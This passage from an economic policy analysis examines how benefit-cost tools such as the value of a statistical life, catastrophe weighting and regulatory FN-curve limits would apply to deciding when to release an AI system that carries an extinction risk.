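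Assuming constant mortality makes even these cut-offs too high for most adults. In Bostrom's model, a 40-year-old has a 2.5% chance of dying next year, and her remaining years are worth 18.2 discounted years at a 3% discount rate. HHS's figures, based on actual death rates, are 23.1 at 3% and 13.7 at 7%. She has more to lose than the model implies because she can expect to live nearly all of the next 20 or 30 years, which discounting affects least. With the HHS figures, her cut-off is about 30% at 3% and below 10% at 7%.

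Bostrom would object to using a 7% rate here because he discounts only for pure time preference, meaning that people care less about later years simply because they are later. He sets aside the practical reasons that economists include in a discount rate. That is a fair point about what the rate should represent, but it doesn't justify the 97% figure, which requires a year of life in the 33rd century to count as much as next year.

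### Can a life-year value cover centuries?

An agency could try to value such a life by multiplying its length by HHS's value per life-year, but the result would depend heavily on the discount rate. Without discounting, 1,400 years at $346,000 each are worth $484 million. At 3% the life is worth about $20 million, and at 7% about $15 million, slightly more than the $14.1 million that HHS assigns to preventing a death.

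None of these numbers is based on evidence about long lives. Researchers estimate the VSL from people who expect to live to about 80 and choose between jobs with slightly different risks. Even among those people, the VSL isn't proportional to remaining years of life. Wage-based estimates put an 18-year-old's VSL at less than half of a 46-year-old's, though the younger worker has far more years left. The data give no reason to expect the VSL to be closer to proportional at 1,400 years.

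The surveys behind Bostrom's curves for the diminishing value of life-years have the same limitation. He uses two standard curves, which give similar launch dates in most of his cases. In his main results, where he discounts future years, even the longest life amounts to about 65 quality-adjusted years. Without discounting, the curves' results differ more. For a choice between 40 and 1,400 years, his preferred curve gives a cut-off of 93% and the other gives 85%. At a 3% discount rate, the preferred curve lowers the cut-off from 44% to 35%.

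A more radical doubt is that years beyond a full lifespan may add almost no value. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and sets a full lifespan at about 70 years. On that view, a 40-year-old would gain very little from the end of ageing, because she can already expect to live most of the years to 70. Her cut-off would be below 10% unless AI also made those years much better. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it seems plausible only while old age brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, which successful AI might prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to have excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but the study concerned months of life and doesn't show whether people would still want to go on living after several centuries.

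The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. Suppose only a tenth of people did, while everyone else still had 40 years left. Without discounting, average life expectancy would rise so much that the cut-off would still be 77%. With a 3% discount rate, it would be 7%. For the other nine-tenths, any risk of extinction would be only a loss, but the launch could still pass the benefit-cost test because of the gains to the tenth who live longer.

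### Killing some people for certain

Bostrom notes that his extinction probability can also stand for the expected share of people the launch kills. A commenter on the online version of the paper pointed out that a plan to kill 97% of humanity for certain, so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, therefore does almost exactly as well under the launch rule as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the plan monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble worse than the plan, because the plan leaves survivors who could rebuild.

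Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models add considerations it omits. He also thought there might be reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers were identical. The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem with different percentages. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is when the risk is still 32%.

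Bostrom is right that killing people differs from letting a technology develop, but neither his arithmetic nor Jones's accounts for the difference. Jones points out that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people feel the two are not the same, which could justify lower cut-offs. The lives-for-lives comparison for the 90-day rule makes the same assumption when it counts a 1% chance of extinction as 83 million deaths worldwide. The objection therefore applies even without very long lives, but they make it harder to ignore because they appear to justify much larger risks.

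### What people value besides their own years

Other commenters objected that people care about more than how long and how well they live. They want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom notes that an old person who would gain from an early launch may prefer a later one for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young person may want an earlier one for the sake of his parents. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. This answers the point about families but doesn't cover concern for people not yet born, which his person-affecting view excludes.

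Even a little of that concern makes a much longer wait acceptable. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is after 8 months, when the risk is 19%. People willing to make the 10% sacrifice could wait almost 11 years, until the risk was about 6%.

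Bostrom defended his approach as one part of a fuller moral view, a part he thinks is worth working out separately. He added that governments do far more for their current citizens than for distant generations, and often leave their successors in debt. His critics pointed out that governments also plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Neither observation settles what an agency should assume about extinction, since a voter who gives her great-grandchildren little weight on pensions might still care a great deal whether humanity survives.

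Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the whole method of replacing preferences with well-being. He guesses that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would most likely dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. No survey supports that guess, but it matters because the benefit-cost test measures what people would give up, not how many years they would gain. If he is right, an agency that asked people directly would find little support for a cut-off as high as Bostrom's, and might not get a usable number. A defender of the models could reply that people misjudge what centuries of healthy life would be worth to them. Haggstrom considers that reply paternalistic and doesn't accept it as a reason to take a 95% chance of killing everyone.

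He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Haggstrom admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Someone could also demand consent for a delay, since the people who would die during a 90-day wait have not agreed to it either. The two cases would be equivalent only if imposing a new risk on people were no worse than withholding a new treatment from them. Doctors and courts usually treat imposing the risk as worse, but the two count equally in both models.

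## Why a price for small personal risks fails for a large shared one

At HHS's VSL of $14.1 million, a person would pay about $1,410 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. The VSL is the marginal rate at which someone trades money for safety, so it applies only while the risk and the payment are both small. At the same rate, a person would pay $1.41 million to remove a 10% risk and about $7 million to remove a 50% risk, but most people will never have $7 million. Agencies seldom need to value such large changes, because a typical policy changes a person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 10,000, according to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. A 1% chance of extinction is 100 times larger than that, and it also falls on everyone at once, which is a separate problem.

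### What one person would pay or accept

Suppose a woman has $1.5 million, counting everything she will earn. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) puts the average American's lifetime consumption close to this, at roughly $1.6 million. Assume her utility rises with the logarithm of her wealth w, so each doubling adds the same amount, and set the utility of being dead at zero. Let K be her utility at her present wealth. One more dollar adds 1 ÷ w to her utility, so her VSL for a tiny risk is K × w. A VSL of $14.1 million requires K to be 9.4.

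If she faces a risk p of dying, her expected utility is (1 − p) × 9.4. Paying an amount P to remove the risk leaves her certain to live but poorer. The most she will pay makes the two situations equally good:

9.4 + ln(1 − P ÷ w) = (1 − p) × 9.4

P = w × (1 − e^(−9.4p))

Now suppose she is safe, and someone offers her an amount C to accept the same risk. She can enjoy the money only if she survives, so the least she will take satisfies:

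(1 − p) × [9.4 + ln(1 + C ÷ w)] = 9.4

C = w × (e^(9.4p ÷ (1 − p)) − 1)

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,410 | $1,409 | $1,411 |
| 0.1% | $14,100 | $14,030 | $14,180 |
| 1% | $141,000 | $135,000 | $149,000 |
| 10% | $1.41 million | $914,000 | $2.8 million |
| 50% | $7.05 million | $1.49 million | $18 billion |

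Her payment levels off because it has to come out of her wealth. To escape certain death, she would give up everything except $124, the point at which life is no better than death in this model. The compensation she would require to accept a risk isn't limited by her wealth, and as the risk grows, she becomes less likely to live to spend it.

The $18 billion depends heavily on log utility, in which utility rises without limit as money increases. Log utility is the case where γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, equals 1. If γ is 2, her utility has a ceiling, and no amount of money would persuade her to accept a risk above 9.6%. The amounts she would pay to remove a risk change much less, to $129,000 for a 1% risk and $727,000 for a 10% risk.

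Evidence on large risks is thin, but it also suggests that payments level off as the risk grows. Martin and Pindyck cite Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, who used Americans' spending on health care and insurance to estimate a VSL of about $8.4 million. From the same data, the three estimated that a person would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death, which they call the value of life "at gunpoint". That figure is hard to reconcile with Martin and Pindyck's remark that someone might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. A person might want to pay that much, but her wealth limits what she can pay.

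This problem arose in practice during the Covid-19 pandemic. At a VSL of $10 million, preventing 100,000 deaths is worth $1 trillion, and Hammitt asked in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* whether that was too much. It might be, because people pay less per unit of risk when the reduction is larger. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* adjusts the VSL for this effect because the policies it compares could change a person's risk of death by nearly 1% in a year. But Hammitt also gives reasons the usual VSL could be too low for such a disease, including dread and uncertainty.

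A second effect, which economists call the "dead anyway" effect, works against the levelling off. Someone who will probably die soon has less reason to save her money, so she will pay more for each small improvement in her chances. At a 50% risk of death, an extra dollar is half as likely to be useful to the woman in the example, so her VSL for a small cut in that risk doubles to $28.2 million. But she would pay only about $3 million per expected death prevented to remove the whole 50% risk, because she runs out of money.

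Estimates for extinction itself come only from models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a person would give up 70% or more of her yearly consumption to cut the risk of immediate extinction from 10% to zero. The woman in the example would give up 61% of her wealth to remove the same risk. The paper's figure is higher partly because its model assumes that people who survive will enjoy abundance created by AI.

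### Payment or compensation?

People exposed to AI risk have not agreed to it, which suggests measuring what they would accept as compensation instead of what they would pay to avoid it. Which measure applies depends on what rights each side has, and that can change the outcome even when the benefits and dangers stay the same. Suppose a company would earn $2 million for each person it exposes to a 10% risk of death. If people have a right to safety, the company must offer each of them $2.8 million, which is more than it would earn, so it does not go ahead. If the company has a right to release its system, people can offer at most $914,000 each to stop it, which is less than it would earn, so it goes ahead.

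Agencies normally use willingness to pay, which treats a company as free to impose a risk unless others pay it not to. That is a strange starting point when the risk falls on everyone. Wage studies measure willingness to accept risk, but only among workers who took the dangerous job, so they leave out people who would have refused it at that wage.

Willingness to accept seems the fairer measure here, but it can create conflicting vetoes. If no sum would compensate someone for a risk above 9.6%, she can veto any project that imposes such a risk on her. Many people would want that veto over a system with a 10% chance of ending humanity. The same standard would let a patient who would probably die during the 90-day wait veto the wait.

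In the example, the two measures differ by about a tenth at a risk of 1%, far less than the gap between HHS's low and high values for the VSL. But surveys and experiments often find that people demand several times what they would pay, even when the stakes are small. An agency that took those answers at face value would put a much higher price on the risks that AI companies impose.

### When everyone is at risk together

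Wage studies measure the extra pay workers want for taking on a risk of death when their family, employer and country would survive them. The VSL formula reflects this through D(w), the utility of leaving wealth w to heirs. In an extinction there are no heirs, so D(w) falls to zero and the gap in utility between living and dying widens. If leaving money to her children would offset a tenth of what a person loses by dying, her VSL for extinction is $14.1 million ÷ 0.9, or $15.7 million. The VSLs on the two sides of the 90-day comparison then no longer cancel, and the break-even cut in extinction risk falls from 0.022 to 0.020 percentage points.

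*The Paradox of Doom* argues that parents can partly insure against their own deaths by having children who will outlive them, but that nothing insures them against a disaster that kills the children too.

Most parents would also pay to protect their children for the children's sake, and a VSL based on a person's own risk leaves this out. Counting what relatives would pay raises the price of deaths during the 90 days as well as deaths from extinction, because a patient's relatives would also have paid to save her. Extinction kills whole families, but this favours waiting only if people would pay more to avoid losing everyone at once than to avoid the same number of separate losses. Giving catastrophes this extra weight needs its own evidence.

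The payments also become harder to finance when a whole population makes them at once. One person can sell a house or borrow against future earnings to remove a 1% risk for $135,000. If every American did so, the bill would be $46 trillion, about a year and a half of national output. They could not all borrow that much at once, and if they all tried to sell their houses, nobody would be left to buy them. They could pay about 15% of national output a year for ten years, if they agreed to start soon enough.

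At higher risks, the total exceeds what people could pay. The 342 million people in the example have $513 trillion between them, counting all their future earnings. At $14.1 million each, their lives come to $4,800 trillion, more than nine times as much. Martin and Pindyck find the same mismatch with a lower VSL. They value the lives of all Americans at about $3,000 trillion, compared with roughly $800 trillion for the next 40 years of GDP, and conclude that adding up individual values overstates what society would pay when a great many lives are at stake.

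*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop a particle collider in court, defends multiplying the value of one life by the number of lives at stake. At $5 million each, six billion lives come to $30 quadrillion. The study argues that Posner was wrong to reduce the price of a life for very unlikely disasters, because a life is worth the same however likely it is to be lost. That is reasonable as a claim about the worth of a life, but the VSL measures what people will pay for safety. As the risk grows, people pay less per unit of risk because they run out of money, not because they value their lives less. Nobody could pay the $30 quadrillion, and it doesn't measure what human lives are worth.

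### The benefit-cost test when the losers are everyone

The benefit-cost test depends on the winners being able to compensate the losers. If an AI system kills everyone, no one has gained and there is no one to compensate. Any compensation would have to come earlier, while everyone is alive and no one knows the outcome.

A defender of the test could reply that no deadly risk allows the dead to be compensated. Extinction differs from other deadly risks because it would also leave no one to pay compensation or to receive it in the victims' place. When a delivery van kills a pedestrian, the family can still receive compensation through an insurer or a court, and the people who gain from cheap deliveries are still there to pay.

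Paying in advance is not enough either if the risk is large, because the people who need compensation are also the only people who could provide it. Compensating every American for a 1% risk would take $51 trillion. Redistributing existing wealth cannot make everyone richer, so the money would have to come from wealth that the AI system creates. A system that doubled everyone's lifetime wealth would compensate them for a risk of up to 6.9% with log utility, or up to 5.1% with γ at 2. But if the compensation comes from the system's own gains, no one is compensating anyone else, and the analyst is asking whether each person would take the gamble, as Jones does when he asks whether to adopt AI.

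The answer may well be yes for someone with shares in the company and no for someone who would lose her job to the system. The test is met if the shareholder could pay her enough to change her mind, whether or not he ever does. Economists often defend leaving such compensation unpaid by arguing that a person who loses from one rule will probably gain from others, so most people gain overall during their lifetimes. Extinction would leave no one alive to receive those later gains, so a developer who imposes the risk would owe people payment in advance or a say in the decision. People not yet born could have neither. In his lecture on the Australian Treasury's site, Leigh points out that they cannot bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, and they cannot pay us to protect them.

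The 90-day rule does better on the test than the release does. The rule's harms are delayed treatments and lost output, and if it works, the people it makes safer will still be alive to compensate others.

### What surveys show

The theory does not cover this case, so it would help to know what people would pay to reduce a danger they share. The EPA reports that people are often willing to pay more when a measure protects others as well as themselves. It has considered counting this concern for others, since most pollution is a shared risk. But some surveys on road safety have found that people offer less for a public programme than for a device that protects only them, perhaps because they distrust the programme or expect others to pay.

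Including people's concern for others also risks double counting. Someone who cares about her neighbours' general well-being also cares about what safety costs them. If the analyst adds her concern for their safety but leaves out her concern for what they pay for it, the total is too high.

Surveys show strong concern about extinction, but no published survey seems to give an amount that people would pay themselves to lower the risk by, say, 0.1 percentage points. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society that deserves far more resources. In the Future of Life Institute's *the psychology of existential risk* (2019), a researcher describes an earlier preliminary study in which most people judged extinction very bad and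 thought governments should spend money to prevent it, but it is easy to support more government spending when the question mentions no tax.

Such a survey might not produce a usable number anyway. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) note in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* that in many surveys, the amount people offer to pay varies too little with the size of the risk reduction. They suggest that the reductions may be too small to mean anything to respondents, and propose a method based on larger ones. If they are right, the usual VSL is uncertain even for the small risks it is meant to cover, and questions about larger risks might help correct it.

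### Several catastrophes at once

Even if an agency knew how much people would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe, it would need to do more than compare that amount with the cost, because people would also pay to prevent pandemics and nuclear attacks, and they can spend their money only once. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when the sums are large, assessing each danger separately can lead to the wrong policy.

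Their simplest example has two disasters, each of which will certainly halve people's consumption at some later date. People can prevent a disaster by giving up a share of their consumption both now and at that date. With γ at 2, they would give up 40% to prevent either disaster, but only 60% to prevent both. If preventing each disaster costs 35%, each project passes a benefit-cost test on its own. But once people have paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, which is less than it costs. The best policy is to prevent only one disaster, and it does not matter which.

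The other disaster also changes what the first project is worth. If there were only one disaster, people would give up 33% to prevent it. When there are two, they would give up 40% to prevent the first, because the second would leave them poorer and a loss hurts more when they have less.

For the general case, let w now be the share of consumption people would give up to prevent a catastrophe, and τ the share that prevention costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

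B = (1 − w)^(1 − γ) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − γ) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of:

(1 + sum of B) ÷ (product of 1 + K)

They summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Suppose preventing one catastrophe is worth 60% of consumption and costs 20%, while preventing another is worth 20% and costs 10%. With γ at 3, preventing only the first scores 4.0, preventing only the second scores 1.3, and preventing both scores 3.5. Society should therefore prevent only the first, even though preventing the second is worth twice what it costs.

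Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, including a very deadly virus, a climate catastrophe and nuclear terrorism, but not AI. They describe their numbers as rough. Preventing each danger passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone. With risk aversion (γ) at 2, the amounts people would pay to prevent each one separately add up to 46% of consumption, but they would pay only 34% to prevent all seven together. The best policy is to prevent five and accept the risk of earthquakes and climate catastrophe. With γ at 4, the best policy is to prevent four. Climate catastrophe is now one of them because higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare but severe losses.

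With log utility, the problem does not arise, and each project can be evaluated separately. The woman with $1.5 million has log utility, so her example cannot show how one danger affects the value of preventing another.

Whether this matters for AI depends on how much money is involved. If the new system would raise US output by 1%, a 90-day wait would cost about 0.25% of a year's output, too little to affect what people would pay to prevent a pandemic. A programme on the scale of Jones's baseline, at 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, clearly would affect it. An agency should compare such a programme with other large projects and consider every combination of them.

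Extinction also differs from the disasters in this model, which leave survivors poorer and so make further losses more painful. A second threat to human survival instead makes removing the first less valuable. If there is a 10% chance that something else will soon end humanity, removing the risk from AI saves about 10% fewer expected years of life. Jones notes that his model could include such risks by discounting the future more heavily, and he expects the effect to be small if the other risks are small.

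### Lives and consumption on one scale

The seven-danger comparison mostly treats catastrophes as losses of income. In their 2020 paper, Martin and Pindyck add disasters that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They use the VSL to find the drop in one living person's consumption that would be as bad for society as one death. If s is the VSL divided by lifetime consumption, a death is as bad as cutting that person's consumption to this fraction of its normal level:

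ε = [1 + s × (γ − 1)]^(1 ÷ (1 − γ))

If s is 7, the middle of the published range, and γ is 2, the fraction is one-eighth. A disaster that kills 5% of the population is then as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption.

Martin and Pindyck apply this to pandemics that arrive every 50 years on average and kill about 4% of people each time. Americans would permanently give up around 10% of their consumption to end that threat, and about two-fifths of this amount reflects the separate danger of economic crises. Martin and Pindyck accept that s may be too high when many people could die. If s is only 2 or 3, Americans would still give up 4% to 9% of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year.

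The conversion works much less well for extinction. The formula treats everyone dying as equal to everyone surviving on a fraction ε of normal consumption. In the paper's main results, where γ is 3, that fraction is roughly a quarter. Yet Martin and Pindyck also write that living on 25% of normal consumption is "far preferable to death" for most people. They can hold both positions because their figure for a death includes the benefit to whoever receives the dead person's wealth. After an extinction nobody receives it, so the formula understates the loss, and people alive today would presumably give up more to prevent extinction than the model implies.

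### Is the linear price good enough for small changes?

Martin and Pindyck defend using the VSL for pandemics because even a severe one gives each person only a small chance of dying. The same reasoning applies to much of the AI debate. A 1% chance that everybody dies is a 1% risk to each person, and a 90-day wait would probably change that risk by far less than 1%.

Suppose the wait cuts the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.95%. Multiplying the change by the VSL gives $7,050 per American. Under the exact formulas, the woman in the example would pay about $7,100 for the cut and would want about $7,140 to give it up, so an analyst who used the VSL would be wrong by little more than 1%. The wait also raises the average American's risk of dying from other causes by 0.022 percentage points, a loss worth about $3,130 on any of these measures, and costs her $220 in lost output. The benefit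 is more than twice the combined loss, so the wait is worthwhile.

The approximation gets worse for large spending programmes. Jones compares a simplified formula with the full solution of his model. When the initial risk is 0.5%, the simplified formula gives optimal spending of about 10% of GDP and the full solution gives 8.3%. At a risk of 1%, the figures are 40% and 15.8%. Solving the model exactly but keeping the value of a dollar fixed gives about 21%, so treating a dollar as equally valuable however much people have already spent explains only part of that second gap. Most of the rest arises because the simplified formula leaves out how quickly extra safety spending becomes less effective. All these figures share the model's mismatch of units, so they are more useful for judging the size of the error than for deciding how much to spend.

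A high starting risk of extinction also changes the comparison between lives lost by waiting and lives saved by reducing the risk. Using the system sooner saves patients only if it does not then kill everyone. If the chance of extinction is 50%, half of the lives lost by waiting would have been lost anyway, so the break-even cut in risk falls from 0.022 to 0.011 percentage points. At a starting risk of 1%, the break-even cut barely changes.

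The linear price fails most seriously for ordinary mortality, where agencies have the most experience. The 0.022% risk is an average over healthy people and people who are already dying. Suppose all 76,000 deaths from the delay occur among 152,000 patients, each with a 50% chance of dying before the treatment arrives. At $14.1 million per expected death, their loss is still $1.1 trillion. But each patient could pay at most $1.49 million to avoid the wait, or $226 billion in total, and using that total would lower the break-even cut to about 0.005 points. If the agency instead asks how much money they would accept in exchange for waiting, the total is $2.8 quadrillion, more than five times everything Americans own and will earn. The break-even figure of 0.022 points therefore holds only if the agency treats the deaths from delay as a small risk spread over the whole population, even though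 doctors could already name many of the patients.

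## Adding weight for catastrophes

The break-even formula equates a 1% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 1% of the population. An agency that thought the chance of extinction was worse could count each death in a catastrophe as more than one ordinary death. Some safety regulators have done something like this for chemical plants, but whether the extra weight is justified has long been disputed.

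Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, compare risks that have the same expected number of deaths. A risk is more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are more spread out, so that both very low and very high tolls are more likely. Catastrophe aversion means preferring the less spread-out risk.

Suppose the US president and vice-president must fly to the same ceremony, and any plane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. If they share a plane, the chance that both die is 1 in 1,000. If they fly separately, it is 1 in a million, but the chance of losing at least one of them nearly doubles. Expected deaths are the same either way, but they fly separately because the country needs at least one of them alive. The economist Schelling gave the opposite advice for a family of four. If one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, the family should fly together,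 because then they will almost certainly all live or all die, and none of them will be left to grieve for the others.

Standard benefit-cost analysis multiplies expected deaths by the VSL, regardless of how the deaths are grouped. The legal scholar Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and the certain loss of 200 people. Each danger has 200 expected deaths, so at $14.1 million per expected death, removing any one of them is worth $2.8 billion. Sunstein would start with the first danger because he thinks losing 200 million people, two-thirds of the US population, is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

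### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Regulators of hazardous sites often use a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. For each number of deaths N, it shows the expected frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Suppose a chemical plant has two possible accidents, one that would kill 20 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000, and another that would kill 100 and has a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000. The curve is at 3 in 10,000 up to 20 deaths, drops to 1 in 20,000 from 21 to 100, and is zero beyond that. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and require the whole curve to stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes such a limit by its starting point and its slope, which determines how quickly the tolerable frequency falls as deaths rise.

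In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the danger was just tolerable.

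That limit covers only one death toll. For inspectors of chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* extended it with a slope of −1, which halves the tolerable frequency when the number of deaths doubles:

Highest tolerable frequency = 0.01 ÷ N

This line gives no extra weight to large accidents. In the same guidance, which it has since withdrawn, HSE also told inspectors that research had cast doubt on explicit weights for scale and that they should rely on expected deaths. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal advice that decisions about whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". HSE (2025) is republishing its 2001 framework online and doesn't intend to change the principles.

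The Dutch line is much steeper. In Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a decree on sites that handle dangerous substances, the government defined "group risk" as the yearly chance that an accident kills at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people. Its reference values were 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000, so the tolerable frequency falls with the square of the number killed:

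Reference frequency = 0.001 ÷ N²

At 50 deaths, the Dutch value is 500 times stricter than the British limit. The plant in the example would pass the British test, but at 100 deaths its risk would be 500 times the Dutch value. Exceeding that value would not automatically have closed the plant, since local authorities only had to take the value into account and explain their decisions. For transport routes, Staatsblad (2013) gives values ten times looser.

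A Dutch planning law that took effect in January 2024 replaced the group-risk test with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, as NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains. These areas show where people inside buildings may not be safe in an accident. In a 2023 letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Gezondheid en milieu*), the responsible minister refused to end the areas at the point where the yearly risk of death falls below 1 in 100 million, because she wanted local authorities to know how far even a very unlikely accident could reach. The squared line remains in some local policy, including the policy described in Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*.

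The Dutch government never applied the squared line to everything. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, its benefit-cost analyses of flood defences give every death the same value, however many people die in one flood. *Natural hazard risk management in Switzerland* (Bründl, 2009) describes a method that calculates the risk to society both with and without an adjustment for aversion. In the Swiss national risk analysis, *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* (Federal Office for Civil Protection, 2025), officials consider aversion when they interpret the results.

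The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in terms of individual risk. An average person near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A similar goal covers cancer. The goals are policy, not regulation, and they don't become stricter when more people live near the plant.

### Extending the limits to extinction

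Extended to the death of all 8.3 billion people, the British line allows a yearly probability of 0.01 ÷ 8.3 billion, or about 1 in a trillion. The Dutch line allows about 10⁻²³. The asteroid estimates that Posner used put the yearly chance of an impact large enough to end humanity near 1 in 100 million. This natural risk is more than 8,000 times the British limit and hundreds of trillions of times the Dutch one.

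These results don't show that society regards a 1-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction as intolerable. Under the British line, one site is allowed about 0.01 expected deaths a year from accidents of a given size or larger, but a country has many sites. Suppose the world had one such site for every 100,000 people. Its 83,000 sites would together be allowed 830 expected deaths a year. If a single technology could use that whole allowance, the tolerable yearly probability of extinction would be 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in a trillion. The benefits also differ in scale. A chemical plant that fails the test can close at some cost to its owners and customers, while the AI system in the example would prevent 10% of all deaths.

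HSE says its limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. *How safe is safe enough?* objects more generally that using uniform limits confuses fairness with efficiency. A limit protects neighbours from bearing too much risk for other people's benefit, but it isn't designed to find the policy that saves the most lives.

Limits on each person's risk are easier to extend to extinction, because if a system might kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability of extinction. The table compares both kinds of limit, assuming for the NRC's goal that accidents kill roughly 200,000 Americans a year.

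| Limit | Implied yearly limit on extinction |
|---|---|
| Dutch reference line for group risk | About 1 in 10²³ |
| British limit for 50 deaths, extended in proportion | About 1 in a trillion |
| NRC goal for prompt deaths | About 1 in 1.7 million |
| Dutch limit on individual risk near new housing | 1 in a million |
| British limit on individual risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 |

### An individual limit for AI

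In all but exceptional cases, HSE treats a yearly risk of death to members of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it normally asks for no further reduction. It says the upper limit "rarely" matters in practice, because most industries keep risks far below it. Even in construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in an accident in 1999–2000.

Whether AI would pass depends on whose forecast a regulator believes. The superforecasters' 0.03% chance of extinction from AI by 2050 averages about 1 in 90,000 a year, which is well within the upper limit but too high for HSE to disregard. The AI experts' 1.1% averages about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is four times the upper limit.

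If releasing the system in the example carries a 1% chance of extinction, and the analyst treats that as the risk for the year of release, the risk is 100 times the limit. A 90-day wait that lowered the chance to 0.95% would leave it at 95 times the limit. The limit rules out both options and doesn't rank them, so an agency that adopted it would have to ban release until the risk was low enough, instead of requiring a fixed wait.

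Such a ban could last a long time. Suppose safety work kept cutting the remaining risk by 70% a year, a rate that lasts less than four months in Bostrom's most optimistic scenario. The risk would take nearly four years to fall from 1% to 1 in 10,000. If we count American lives with no extra weight for catastrophes, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches 0.075%, after a little over two years. Waiting the remaining 20 months would lose about 520,000 lives to delayed treatment and save an expected 220,000 from extinction.

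Someone could accept these numbers and still defend the limit. HSE explains that an upper limit rests on equity, the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. On that view, saving more patients doesn't entitle a company to impose a larger risk on everyone else, though the patients who die waiting could claim the same right to protection.

### Raising deaths to a power

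A weight, unlike a limit, still allows an agency to trade one danger against another. The usual form raises the number of deaths in an event to a power a:

Weighted deaths = probability of the event × N^a

Each death then counts as N^(a − 1) ordinary deaths. If a is 1, deaths get no extra weight, as on the British line. The Dutch line corresponds to an a of 2, but the match isn't exact because a limit depends on the worst point on the FN curve, while a weight adds up all the possible accidents. If a is 1.2, each death counts as 1.6 ordinary deaths in an accident that kills 10 people and as 4 in one that kills 1,000. In an extinction, each death counts as 51 if the agency considers only Americans and as 96 if it considers everyone.

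Rheinberger and Treich cite a proposal by Bohnenblust and Slovic to multiply weighted deaths by the VSL. At HHS's central value, cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth $480 billion to Americans without the weighting. With *a* set to 1.2, it would be worth about $25 trillion, or four-fifths of the country's yearly output. That is $72,000 per person, whereas the woman with $1.5 million would pay only about $1,410 to lower her own risk by the same amount. Because the larger figure far exceeds what people would pay for their own safety, an agency that used it would have to show that people care about avoiding a catastrophe for other reasons.

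For the 90-day rule, the result also depends on whether the analyst counts the 76,000 American deaths from delay as one catastrophe or as separate events. Rheinberger and Treich define a catastrophe by the total number of deaths, whether or not they share a cause, a place or a time. On that definition, 76,000 deaths from one decision are themselves a catastrophe and deserve extra weight. It also seems natural to count each death separately, because they happen in different hospitals. The table shows the smallest cut in extinction risk that would justify the wait under each approach.

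| Power (a) | Deaths from delay counted separately | Deaths from delay counted as one event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1.5 trillion | 1 in 20 million |

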